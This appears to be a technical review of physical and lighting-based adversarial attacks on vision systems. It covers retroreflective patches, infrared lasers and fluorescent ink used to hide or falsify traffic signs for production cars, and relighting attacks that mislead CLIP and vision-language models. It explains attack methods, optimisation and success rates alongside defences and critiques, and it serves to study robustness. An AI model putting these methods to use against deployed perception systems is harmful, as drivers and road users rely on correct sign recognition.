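The two filters are at right angles, so θ is 90 degrees and the share is zero. A retroreflective patch largely preserves the polarisation of the light it returns, so the camera filter blocks its reflection. A matt surface scrambles the polarisation, and about half of its light gets through. The patch therefore looks dark to the camera, while the rest of the sign stays visible.

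A filter on the camera alone can't separate the two reflections, because without a filter on the headlight both are unpolarised and lose the same share of their light. When Tsuruoka and colleagues tried this, the attack on the stop sign still succeeded on 89% of images with one model and 4% with the other. The attack on the 65 mph sign succeeded on all images with both models. They attribute the improvement on the stop sign to less light reaching the camera overall.

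With both filters, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% for both stop sign models and the 65 mph sign detector. It fell to 25% for the 65 mph sign classifier, hence the paper's claim of "at least 75%". The models still read every unpatched sign correctly. The blocked patch leaves a dark area that is barely visible on red but stands out on white, which may explain the remaining errors.

A carmaker would have to fit filters to the camera and every headlight and align them precisely. If the camera filter were off by 10 degrees, 3% of the patch's reflection would get through. A patch made from the white sheet in the earlier example would then still be more than 50 times as bright as white matt paint viewed through the same filter.

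The filters also waste light. An ideal polariser on the headlights blocks half the beam, which dims the road for both the driver and the camera. The camera's filter then blocks half the light reflected by matt surfaces, and it also blocks about half the camera's light during the day. The researchers suggest brighter headlights, which would need more power and cooling and would still have to meet glare rules.

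A larger problem is that the explanation depends on ordinary signs having a matt face. If a road sign is retroreflective all over, the filters should darken all of it, including the parts the car needs to read. The tests covered stationary signs at 15 metres, and nobody optimised a patch against the filters. Driving tests with new, fully retroreflective signs would be the obvious next step.

### Infrared lasers and fluorescent ink

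In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser, which people can't see, on a sign. The camera image showed a grainy purple, magenta or orange spot where the laser hit. Camera sensors respond to some infrared light, so most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some car cameras lack the filter so that they perform better in the dark.

In the main indoor tests, the attack succeeded in every trial. In outdoor tests with a car moving at up to 13 km/h, it made models fail on at least 80.5% of frames, and it generally worked better at night. The daytime tests took place at 982 lux, much dimmer than full sun, and Sato and colleagues say the attack is unlikely to work in strong sunshine without a much more powerful laser. They recommend infrared filters or a detector for the grainy pattern. In a small test, their detector found 92% of attacks at night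 but raised a false alarm on 6.7% of normal signs.

Fluorescent ink works even against cameras that have an infrared filter. The ink is almost transparent in ordinary light but glows in visible colours under an ultraviolet lamp, so the camera records coloured patches on the sign. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of at least 98.31% in low light for attacks that make a model misread a sign or detect a false one, and at least 87.81% for attacks that hide a sign. A trial counts only if the model reads the sign correctly while the lamp is off, which excludes most errors unrelated to the attack.

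The ink is invisible until the lamp comes on, when people can see the glow too. It also becomes slightly visible over several days. Both attacks require someone to place a lamp or laser near the sign, whereas the retroreflective patch needs only the victim's headlights. But the operator can switch on a lamp for a single car, while the patch affects any car whose headlights reach it.

The two groups disagree about how many cameras the infrared attack could affect. Yuan and colleagues say most commercial cameras have infrared filters, which makes the attack easy to counter. Sato and colleagues say carmakers rarely disclose whether their cameras have these filters, but cite earlier work reporting that Tesla's Model 3 cameras have none. Both could be right, since cars are a small part of the camera market.

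Neither experiment shows whether a production system would misread the signs. Sato and colleagues used separate cameras and research models. Yuan and colleagues recorded video with the front cameras of a Tesla Model Y, but analyzed it with research models on a computer. Their experiment provides evidence about what a Tesla's cameras record, but it did not test how Tesla's software interprets the video.

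### Two production cars and one patched sign

Tsuruoka and colleagues tested the built-in sign recognition of two 2024 cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan Note. They drove each car towards one Japanese 30 km/h sign from 50 metres away at 5 km/h, 20 times with the patch and 20 times without.

Without the patch, the Toyota recognised the sign in 95% of runs and the Nissan in 90%. With it, the rates fell to 40% and 25%. The reported attack success rates of 60% and 75% therefore include runs in which the system might have missed the sign anyway. The patch caused failures in about 58% and 72% of the runs in which the system would otherwise have read the sign. In the paper's illustrated examples, the Toyota kept displaying an earlier limit of 50 km/h, and the Nissan displayed 60 km/h.

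The drop is much too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. With 12 failures in 20 runs, the Toyota's true failure rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. More runs would narrow this range for this patch and sign, but they wouldn't show how often the attack would work on other speed limits, stop signs or other cars.

### Printed patches on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test with a very different result. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tried to hide signs from them with printed patches. They don't disclose which models they tested, but say the four came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

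The researchers chose three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests, and optimised each on two substitute detectors. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and patch. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised every unpatched sign.

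The printed patches failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. The two successes were among the 12 combinations with a stop sign, and in both, the patch hid the sign from the same car in all three runs. The patches hid the 25 mph sign in none of the other 18 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

Each combination had only three runs, and a patch that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. Some of the combinations with no successes may therefore have a moderate success rate, but bad luck is very unlikely to explain most of the 28. The high success rates on research models did not carry over to these cars.

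### What a remembered sign changes

Wang and colleagues think one reason may be how production systems store signs. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run, even after a minute, and cleared it only when they passed its position. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

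To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single correct detection stays in memory. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the system to store a sign. If the attack succeeds with probability x in each stretch, independently of the others, the chances over the whole approach are:

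hiding a sign = x^m

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding a sign succeeds in 3% of approaches because it must work in all five, while creating a false sign succeeds in 97% because it needs to work in only one. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to the three hiding attacks, using research models whose internals the attacker knew. The success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

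The calculation probably overstates how hard it is to hide the sign, because errors from a fixed patch, like those from a fixed shadow, are not independent. In the extreme case, the patch works either for the whole approach or not at all, and the chance of hiding the sign stays at 50%. This matters less for an attack that is very weak over one stretch. One of the patches fooled the model on only 10% of frames between five and ten metres, so a car that remembers signs it has detected would probably detect the sign there.

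Memory also can't fully explain the results on the cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, while a car with memory was fooled by two. The patches may have transferred badly to unfamiliar software. Wang and colleagues describe memory as a possible major factor. Separating its effect from that of poor transfer would require an experiment with access to the cars' internal detections.

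### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies tested different conditions:

| | Wang and colleagues | Tsuruoka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Four, from the 2023 and 2024 model years | Toyota Yaris and Nissan Note, 2024 |
| Signs | US stop and 25 mph | Japanese 30 km/h |
| Patch | Printed | Retroreflective |
| Light | Bright sun | Dim enough for headlights to trigger the patch |
| Runs | 3 for each of 30 combinations | 20 per car |
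| Signs recognised without attack | 100% | 95% and 90% |
| Attack success | 6.67% overall, 0% on the speed limit | 60% and 75% |

Both studies may have tested Toyota and Nissan models, but cars from the same maker can have different cameras and software. Tsuruoka and colleagues note that earlier attacks on speed limit signs had a 0% success rate on commercial systems, and they attribute their own attack's advantage to retroreflection. That is plausible, but the cars, the sign and the lighting changed as well as the patch, and any of them could explain part of the difference. Testing printed patches on the same Japanese sign at night, with the same two cars, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

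They also suggest that memory made their attack less successful on the cars than on research models, but describe it as lasting only "a very short time". Wang and colleagues, whom they cite for this, found that it lasted a long time in three of their four cars. It is not known whether the Yaris and the Note have a long memory.

If production cars remember signs for a long time after detecting them, the retroreflective patch may be better suited to hiding some signs than others. At 25 km/h, a car crosses each of the seven five-metre bands between 50 and 15 metres from the sign in 0.72 seconds. Multiplying the success rates in those bands gives the attack on the stop sign a 41% chance of fooling the research detector in all seven, and an 11% chance of fooling the classifier. For the 65 mph sign, the chances are 100% and 98%. A long memory would therefore weaken the attack on the stop sign but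 hardly affect the attack on the speed limit sign, the type that the patch hid from the production cars.

When a car misreads a sign instead of missing it, the outcome depends on which reading it keeps. Wang and colleagues explain that the attack has to work far from the sign if the car keeps its first reading, and close to the sign if later readings replace it. The retroreflective attack on stop signs works best far from the sign, so it would do more harm in a car that keeps the first reading.

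The low test speeds probably made it harder to hide a sign in both studies. At 5 km/h, a car takes 36 seconds to cover 50 metres, and one correct detection in that time can be enough to defeat the attack. At 50 km/h, it takes 3.6 seconds. If an attack had an independent 95% chance of working in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach 16% of the time at 5 km/h and 83% of the time at 50 km/h. Both groups may therefore have underestimated the danger at normal speeds for cars that remember a detected sign for a long time, although motion blur and vibration could make a patch less effective at those speeds.

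Both groups judged the results by the dashboard display, so a failure means the driver saw no speed limit or the wrong one. Neither measured whether a car changed speed or ran a stop sign. The test signs were temporary, so no map could have corrected the cameras. Wang and colleagues found that 12 of 13 brands with sign recognition mention only a camera in their manuals or on their websites, which suggests that most don't check signs against a map but doesn't prove it.

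## Relighting photographs to mislead vision-language models

Liu and colleagues relight the whole scene, whereas the attacks on traffic signs shade or brighten part of one object. Their Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) places simulated lamps in a photograph, uses a generative model to redraw the picture under that light, and searches for the lamp arrangement that most misleads CLIP. The smallest of the four CLIP models they tested labelled 97% of the original photographs correctly but only 46% of the relit ones. However, randomly placed lamps caused about half of that drop, and all the tests were digital.

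Liu and colleagues posted a preprint in March 2025 and presented it that October at ICCV, a computer vision conference. The abstract in the conference proceedings makes the same claims as the preprint's, and the conference supplement describes the same search on the same number of photographs. Neither gives accuracy figures, so all the accuracy figures for ITA in this report come from the preprint.

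### Lamps as a formula

The four numbers for each lamp are its horizontal and vertical position, its brightness I and its radius r, which sets how far the light spreads. At a point z that lies d pixels from the centre of a lamp, the light from all the lamps adds up to:

F(z) = sum over all lamps of I × exp(−d² ÷ 2r²)

Each lamp's brightness follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, falling to 61% of its peak at a distance of one radius, 14% at two and 1% at three.

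Suppose lamp A has a brightness of 1.0 and a radius of 50 pixels. Lamp B is 80 pixels to its right, with a brightness of 0.8 and a radius of 40:

| Point | Light from A | Light from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of A | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Midway between A and B | 0.73 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| 100 pixels below A | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Of these points, the one between the lamps is the brightest, so a few overlapping lamps can produce a pattern of light that no single spot could. The light also fades gradually, whereas the sign attacks treat each pixel as either inside or outside the shadow or spot. Liu and colleagues say this sharp division can leave visible breaks in the picture.

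The formula treats the scene as flat. It gives a cat and the wall behind it the same light if they are equally far from the lamp in the picture. A real lamp beside the cat would light the cat more strongly and cast its shadow on the wall. The relighting model has to add these effects from what it has learned about how scenes look.

The experiments used three lamps with radii between 10 and 50 pixels. Many photographs in COCO, the collection the group used, measure 640 by 480 pixels. At that size, more than two thirds of the picture is at least two radii from every lamp, even if all three lamps have the largest radius. The light map is therefore mostly dark, but this doesn't determine how dark the redrawn picture will be.

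In a separate test, the attack worked best with two lamps, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why they used three. The third lamp adds four numbers for the search to adjust, and the search can't switch it off because the lowest brightness allowed is 0.5.

### How IC-Light redraws the picture

IC-Light, the relighting model in ITA, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. The original photograph and the desired light guide each step. An encoder first compresses both into a smaller grid of numbers, the model removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. This process generates a new picture of the scene rather than adjusting the brightness of the original.

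In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same model, IC-Light, for another attack and explain how its training keeps the lighting consistent. Light from different sources adds up, so a point with a brightness of 20 under one lamp and 30 under another should have a brightness of 50 under both, before the camera's nonlinear processing. Training encourages IC-Light to follow this rule. This constrains the lighting well but doesn't guarantee that the model preserves every small feature of a photograph.

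Users normally specify the light they want from IC-Light with a text description or a background picture. Yang and colleagues found that both methods also change the content of the photograph, especially the background. They instead supply a plain image of coloured light, which they say changes only the illumination. They support this claim with examples but no measurements.

### What the search rewards

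ITA scores each arrangement of lamps using a loss with three terms. The main term is the negative logarithm of the probability CLIP assigns to the correct label. In the earlier example of the dog that CLIP took for a fox, the probability of "dog" fell from 88% to 27%, which raised this term from 0.13 to 1.31.

The second term, which has a weight of 0.1, measures how different the relit picture looks from the original. It is the sum of the squared differences between the two pictures' features at several layers of a separate, pretrained network. This matches human judgement better than comparing pixels does, and the term is meant to prevent pictures that are far too bright or too dark.

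A third term keeps the lamps from merging into a single spot. Any pair closer than 50 pixels incurs a penalty of 50 minus the distance, weighted by 0.01. For two otherwise identical lamps 20 pixels apart, the weighted penalty is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3.

The formulas in the paper can't be exactly what the group ran. They add the three terms together, and the supplement says the search maximises the sum. That would favour crowded lamps and pictures that look different from the original, which the two penalties are meant to discourage. Minimising the sum would fix the penalties but favour correct labels. The code probably subtracts the penalties from the main term, which would fit the description.

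The printed formula also omits the factor of 100 by which CLIP usually multiplies its similarities. Without that factor, the main term in the dog example would rise by less than 0.02, and a spacing penalty of 0.3 would far outweigh that increase. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the group's code to know how much weight the search gave to preserving the picture's appearance.

### CMA-ES, step by step

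According to Liu and colleagues, the diffusion steps in IC-Light make it impossible to calculate how a small change in a lamp would change the loss, so they used the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES), which needs only the loss of each candidate.

CMA-ES keeps a probability distribution over promising lighting arrangements instead of a single best one. The distribution has a centre, an overall size and a shape, which is given by a covariance matrix that records which settings should change together. In each round, the program draws 20 candidates at random from the distribution, relights the photograph with each and uses CLIP's scores to rank them. It then moves the centre towards the best candidates and reshapes the distribution to favour the directions in which they lie.

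The raw numbers q in the cloud can take any value, so the program converts them into allowed lamp settings with the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1:

brightness = 0.75 + 0.25 × tanh(q), which stays between 0.5 and 1.0

radius = 30 + 20 × tanh(q), which stays between 10 and 50 pixels

Take just these two settings for one lamp, with the centre of the cloud at zero for both. That corresponds to a brightness of 0.75 and a radius of 30. Suppose these are the best three candidates in the first round, with weights that favour the higher ranks:

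| Rank | q for brightness | q for radius | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The new centre is the weighted average of the three good candidates, 0.59 for brightness and −0.32 for radius, so the next round's lamps will have a brightness of around 0.88 and a radius of around 24 pixels. All three were brighter and narrower than the old centre, so the cloud stretches in that direction, and later candidates will tend to combine higher brightness with a smaller radius. The cloud also grows if the centre keeps moving the same way from round to round, which lets the search take longer steps, and shrinks if the moves cancel out.

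With three lamps, the search has twelve numbers to adjust. It tries 20 candidates per round for up to 200 rounds, or at most 4,000 versions of each photograph, and stops early if the loss no longer improves. Liu and colleagues say this takes about 40 minutes per photograph on one graphics card, or roughly a day for all 300 photographs on eight cards. That is too slow for an attack on live video, but someone could still prepare a few pictures in advance.

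Their reason for avoiding gradients is overstated. Yang and colleagues calculate gradients through IC-Light, which is possible because every denoising step is a differentiable neural network operation. The calculation takes a lot of memory and would also require access to CLIP's internals, so a search that needs only scores is still a sensible choice.

### Four CLIP models and 300 photographs

Liu and colleagues took 300 COCO photographs that clearly show an object from one of 30 categories, such as bears, pizzas, umbrellas, traffic lights and stop signs. CLIP had to choose among all 80 of COCO's labels. The table gives the share of pictures that each model labelled correctly:

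| Pictures | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Natural-light attack | 94% | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Shadow attack | 84% | 79% | 82% | 95% |
| Random relighting | 71% | 67% | 81% | 93% |
| ITA | 46% | 51% | 64% | 84% |

The columns run from the smallest model to the largest. The group reports an attack success rate of 54% on OpenCLIP. This is 100 minus 46, so it includes the 3% of photographs that the model had misread before the attack. Leaving those out lowers the rate only slightly, to about 53%. On EVA-CLIP, the attack succeeded on roughly one photograph in seven.

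Random relighting alone accounted for 26 of the 51 points OpenCLIP lost and 26 of the 42 points OpenAI's model lost. Optimising the lamps increased the losses considerably, but a large part of the effect comes from passing a photograph through IC-Light with almost any lamps. This is more worrying than a pure worst-case result if ordinary changes in light have the same effect, but it means very little if the losses come from IC-Light redrawing the photograph.

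OpenCLIP also seems to misread some photographs under many kinds of light and others under almost none. Random relighting fooled it on about 27% of the pictures it had read correctly. If every relighting had that same chance of working on every photograph, 20 attempts would fool the model on more than 99% of them. Yet it still labelled 46% correctly after a search that could try thousands. Knowing what the easily misread photographs have in common, perhaps a small object or a dark background, would be more useful than knowing the average failure rate.

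Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more resistant, and EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four, did lose the least. But OpenAI's model lost 42 points and Meta-CLIP lost 34, although their image encoders are the same size, so something else, most likely their training data, also makes a difference. Comparing four models with different training can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training data.

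### Why the sign attacks did so little

The shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues, which fooled sign classifiers more than 90% of the time, lowered these models' scores by 3 to 16 points. The light spots of Hsiao and colleagues lowered them by at most 3. These results alone are not enough to conclude that VLMs are nearly immune to simple lighting attacks.

But the models' task was much easier than reading signs. A shadow can cause a speed limit sign to be misread just by making a 25 look like a 35. To mislead a model about a COCO photograph of a zebra, it has to make the zebra look more like one of 79 other categories, few of which have stripes. The photograph also shows the animal's surroundings, which help to identify it, whereas a sign fills its crop.

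The comparison also favours ITA because Liu and colleagues kept the older attacks' original settings and changed only the target model. The light-spot attack was therefore presumably limited to its usual 120 queries, compared with up to 4,000 for ITA, and its generator had learned how light looks on traffic signs, not on fur or food.

A larger search is not the whole explanation, though. Random relighting, with no search, did twice as much damage to OpenCLIP as the optimised shadows. On Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP, the two attacks were within two points of each other. Relighting the whole picture is evidently more effective than shading part of it, at least on some models. A fairer test would give all three attacks the same number of queries and run them on traffic signs as well as photographs.

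### Captions and questions

Liu and colleagues did not run the search on larger VLMs. They took the pictures that had been hardest for a CLIP image encoder and showed them to six models built on the same encoder. GPT-4 then graded the answers. These are the shares of questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Image encoder | Original | Natural light | Shadow | Random relighting | ITA |
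|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 68% | 68% | 67% | 59% | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | OpenAI CLIP | 64% | 63% | 64% | 50% | 43% |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP | 45% | 39% | 44% | 40% | 19% |
| BLIP-2 | OpenAI CLIP | 63% | 58% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 54% | 53% | 54% | 51% | 33% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 68% | 64% | 62% | 57% | 44% |

The attack transfers well, but only in a limited sense, because an attacker has to know or guess which encoder a VLM contains. The group doesn't report how pictures optimised on one encoder affect a VLM that uses another.

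Every score in the original table is a whole number, although 300 questions would normally produce fractions such as 63.33%. The group probably asked about 100 questions, or else rounded the scores. With 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by seven points, which is the whole difference between random relighting and ITA for LLaVA-1.6. That model's drop from 64% to 43% is too large to dismiss as chance, so the table gives clear evidence that relighting lowers its score but only weak evidence that the search adds anything. The search clearly contributes for OpenFlamingo, where it lowered the score by another 21 points after random relighting had lowered it by 5.

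In the two models with EVA-CLIP, the encoder still labelled 84% of the relit photographs correctly, a loss of only 14 points, but the models' answers got worse by 21 and 24 points. This may be because relighting leaves the main object recognisable but hides or alters smaller things. Recognising a bus takes less detail than saying what is written on it or how many people are beside it.

ITA degraded captions less. GPT-4 scored how well each caption matched the picture's reference description, and ITA lowered the six models' scores by 10 to 16 points, from 70–79 to 54–64. Random relighting accounted for 3 to 10 of those points. A model can write a vague caption when it can't make out part of a picture, but it has to commit to an answer when asked a question.

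The group again concludes that larger models are more robust, but the captioning results don't support this well. LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, lost slightly more performance than the BLIP-2 version with 3.4 billion.

### How natural the pictures look

Liu and colleagues say that ITA misleads models while keeping "a high naturalness score". They had GPT-4o rate the pictures on a four-point scale for natural appearance, physical consistency and signs of manipulation. The original photographs averaged 3.65, and the pictures that fooled OpenCLIP averaged 2.11, the same as the shadow attack. For the other three models, ITA scored between 2.15 and 2.17, slightly above the shadow attack and equal to or slightly above the light spots. These scores are low, so the claim holds only in comparison with the other attacks, which also received low ratings.

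Most of the drop in score came from the relighting itself. Pictures relit with random lamps scored between 2.24 and 2.56, so the search lowered the score by at most another 0.45 points.

The group reports no ratings by people, and GPT-4o is a doubtful substitute because it is itself a VLM. Unusual lighting might affect its ratings more or less than a person's. Nobody appears to have done the more basic check that people can still name the objects in the relit photographs. If a phone is almost invisible in the dark, labelling it "remote" is an understandable mistake. The group's examples include a phone, and "remote" is one of the wrong labels. The researchers find the published examples recognisable, but they chose those examples.

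### LightD, in which ChatGPT picks the light

Yang and colleagues published their attack, LightD, in May 2025. It first gives the photograph to ChatGPT, which picks two colours and a direction from fixed lists. A simple function then draws an image that fades from one colour to the other in that direction, and IC-Light relights the photograph to match.

The attack then runs two rounds of optimisation. The first adjusts the colours and the balance between them, moving each value by a small, fixed amount in the direction that raises the victim model's loss. The second does the same to every pixel of the light image. It also resizes the light image five times and adds up the gradients, to avoid a pattern that works at only one resolution. The loss includes a term that keeps CLIP's encoding of the picture close to its encoding of the original, as a proxy for looking natural.

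LightD needs far more access than ITA, which needs only CLIP's scores. LightD calculates gradients through the victim model, so the attacker must have that model's internals and the correct caption or answer. Yang and colleagues describe the models they attacked as open-source, and they don't report testing whether the relit images fool other models.

They attacked 1,000 photographs from each of several collections and compared LightD with six earlier attacks that change an image's colour, brightness or sharpness. For captions, the table gives CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people and gives more weight to informative words. For questions, it gives the share answered correctly. Lower means a stronger attack:

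| Task and photographs | Model | Original | LightD | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | CLIPCap | 1.094 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| Captions, COCO | BLIP | 1.355 | 0.502 | 0.619 |
| Captions, COCO | BLIP-2 | 1.330 | 0.811 | 0.835 |
| Questions, COCO | BLIP | 86.5% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Questions, COCO | BLIP-2 | 56.8% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| Questions, DAQUAR | BLIP | 24.2% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
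| Questions, DAQUAR | BLIP-2 | 15.9% | 8.5% | 6.9% |

LightD is clearly effective, but its lead over other attacks is small in most rows, and it loses in two. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the best attack on question answering for both models and both collections. The scores on DAQUAR, a set of questions about indoor scenes, are also hard to interpret because the models got at least three quarters of the answers wrong before the attack.

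The case for LightD therefore depends on its pictures looking more natural. The group measured this with NIQE, an automatic quality score for which lower is better. On COCO captions, LightD's pictures for BLIP-2 scored 8.35, better than the untouched photographs (9.52). The smooth finish of a diffusion model probably improved the score, and NIQE doesn't measure whether the light is believable. Against BLIP on the same task, LightD scored 9.78, worse than the originals (5.79) and five of the six earlier attacks.

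Having ChatGPT choose the starting colours adds very little to the attack. BLIP-2's caption score fell to 0.811 with ChatGPT's choices and to 0.829 with random ones. The group says ChatGPT's choices look better, but it asked ChatGPT for a combination that should "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggested black as one option. Those instructions are poorly suited to producing natural lighting.

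The second round of optimisation caused most of the drop in caption score. Adjusting only the colours lowered the score from 1.330 to 1.136, while adjusting only the pixels of the light image lowered it to 0.868. A person could reproduce two colours of light in a room, but no ordinary lamp could produce a light image with separately tuned pixels. Such an image may work much like the faint pixel noise of older digital attacks, except that it passes through IC-Light first.

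Both groups tested BLIP-2 on COCO questions. LightD lowered its score by 16 points, while ITA lowered the scores of two BLIP-2 versions by 21 and 25 points, despite having no access to the model's internals. The larger drops don't show that ITA is the stronger attack, because the photographs, questions and scoring methods all differed. LightD's extra term, which keeps the altered picture close to the original as measured by CLIP, may also have limited its effect.

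### Changed light or lost detail

Both attacks are based on the assumption that IC-Light changes the lighting but not the content. If it also blurs a face, drops a small object or smooths away a texture, the model may be failing because the picture has lost detail rather than because the lighting changed. The prompt to ChatGPT, the mostly dark light maps and the large drops in performance on questions all make lost detail a serious possibility.

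The results of Yang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. ALA, an earlier attack that adjusts the light and shade of the existing picture without redrawing it, lowered BLIP's accuracy on COCO questions from 86.5% to 79.8%, a much smaller drop than LightD's. This suggests that changing brightness alone does limited harm. But the SemanticAdv attack, which changes colours without redrawing the picture, lowered accuracy to 61.2%, nearly as far as LightD did. A large effect therefore doesn't require redrawing, and LightD's coloured light could account for much of its success. This explanation fits ITA less well, because ITA's lamps have no colour setting.

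A direct test would need four versions of every photograph:

| | Original detail | Redrawn detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Original light** | The photograph itself | IC-Light, told to reproduce the existing light |
| **New light** | The photograph, with the new brightness applied to its own pixels | ITA |

Only two of these exist. The missing one at the top right is easy to make and would show how much redrawing alone lowers accuracy. If OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% on pictures redrawn with unchanged light, the random relighting result would have little to do with light. If it fell only to 96%, most of the objection would disappear.

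To make the image at the bottom left, a program darkens each area of the original photograph to match the average brightness of the relit version. Where an area averages 100 in the original and 40 in the relit version, the program multiplies the original pixels by 0.4. White lettering at 150 on paint at 75 becomes 60 on 30, so the area is darker, but the letters are still twice as bright as the paint and as sharp as before.

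IC-Light is a diffusion model, so it draws a slightly different picture each time it starts from different noise. Liu and colleagues mention this randomness as a cause of overexposed or underexposed pictures. Over thousands of attempts, a search may also select a picture in which IC-Light happened to garble the object, and the resulting error would be wrongly attributed to the lamps. Redrawing the selected lamp arrangement 20 times from fresh noise would show whether this had happened. If the vision-language model errs on 18 of the 20 pictures, the lamps are responsible, but if it errs on only three, the original success was mostly chance.

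Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, used a control of this kind for darkness. Low light harms a photograph by making it dim and by letting the sensor's random noise show through. They darkened indoor scenes to five levels, from a quarter of the original light to 1/512 of it, and made two versions at each level, one with simulated sensor noise and one without. Comparing a VLM's answers on the two versions shows how much the noise lowers its accuracy.

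Even the version without noise loses some detail at the darkest level. After the software applies the usual brightness curve, a white pixel drops from 255 to about 15, so a file that stores whole numbers can use only 16 of the 256 brightness levels. Dimming and loss of detail can't be fully separated in extreme darkness, but they can be in the milder range where people still see well.

A physical test would avoid the redrawing problem, since real lamps don't redraw the objects they light. Nobody has reported setting up ITA's lamps around a real object and photographing the result. An attacker in a real room also can't remove the existing light, which IC-Light can do. Later work is closer to real scenes. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) studies light that an attacker could physically deploy, and *Shedding Light on VLN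 Robustness* changes the indoor lighting around navigation agents.

### Lighting tests on newer models

Both experiments used old VLMs, with LLaVA-1.6 dating from early 2024 and BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP from 2023. Nobody appears to have published results for ITA or LightD on a general-purpose VLM released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested newer models under difficult lighting, but without an attacker searching for the lighting that misleads them most.

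*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and several versions of Qwen, on about 7,200 examples of scenes that a robot might face. Lighting is one of four kinds of difficulty in the test, along with awkward materials, viewpoints and arrangements of objects. The lighting examples are pictures that are too bright or too dark, overall or in one area.

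Part of the test used ordinary pictures edited to make them harder, with the same questions asked before and after the edits. The Qwen3.6 models' score fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, and the older Qwen3-VL models' score fell from 51.0% to 35.5%. The newer models lost more but still did better on the edited pictures. Two other model families, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, lost less than one percentage point, but they started at only 10% and 12%, so their small losses don't show robustness.

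These drops combine all the difficulties in that part of the test, so they don't measure the effect of lighting alone. Wu and colleagues report that lighting and materials mostly affect how well models recognise objects and judge their state, while the arrangement of objects has more effect on how well models locate them. As with ITA's pictures, an edit meant to darken a scene may also change something else in it. The group checked whether the edited pictures still lined up with the originals and marked the target objects again if they did not. This corrects for objects that moved, but not for lost texture.

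Darkness has the clearest effect. Every VLM that Park and colleagues tested did worse as the indoor scenes got darker. Brightening the images with software first helped at some levels of darkness, but not reliably, and it never restored the accuracy of a well-lit scene. *SynDORBench* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested reached an F1 score of 0.8 at night, although many did so comfortably by day. (F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Night-vision enhancement recovered part of the loss.

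Larger models did not reliably do better in that test. The smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3 tended to beat the larger ones overall, while mid-sized models looked more promising at night. One reason for such mixed results may be that either a VLM's image encoder or its language model can fail. *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) adds an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, to Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both models then extracted image features in extreme light that were close to those from normal light, but the weaker language model handled the remaining differences less well. A stronger language model may therefore make up for some of the image encoder's errors. That would fit ITA's results on questions, where the two largest models, both LLaVA, lost the smallest share of their correct answers.

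## Coloured light projected into a real scene

In a Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attack (MSLA), an attacker shines a triangle of coloured light on part of a scene to make a vision-language model misread it. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (April 2026), Zhao, Hu and colleagues added simulated triangles to the 300 photographs used to test ITA. The accuracy of four CLIP models fell from at least 93% to between 11% and 36%. The simulated triangles behave more like tinted film laid over the picture than like light, so these results probably overstate what a lamp can do. The group also lit real objects and filmed them.

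### Whether it was the first

Zhao and colleagues wrongly call MSLA the first physical attack on VLMs. OpenAI had already reported in 2021 that photographs of handwritten text often fool CLIP, and that the attack needs only pen and paper (Goh et al., 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). The Decoder describes an example in which CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a note with "iPod" handwritten on it.

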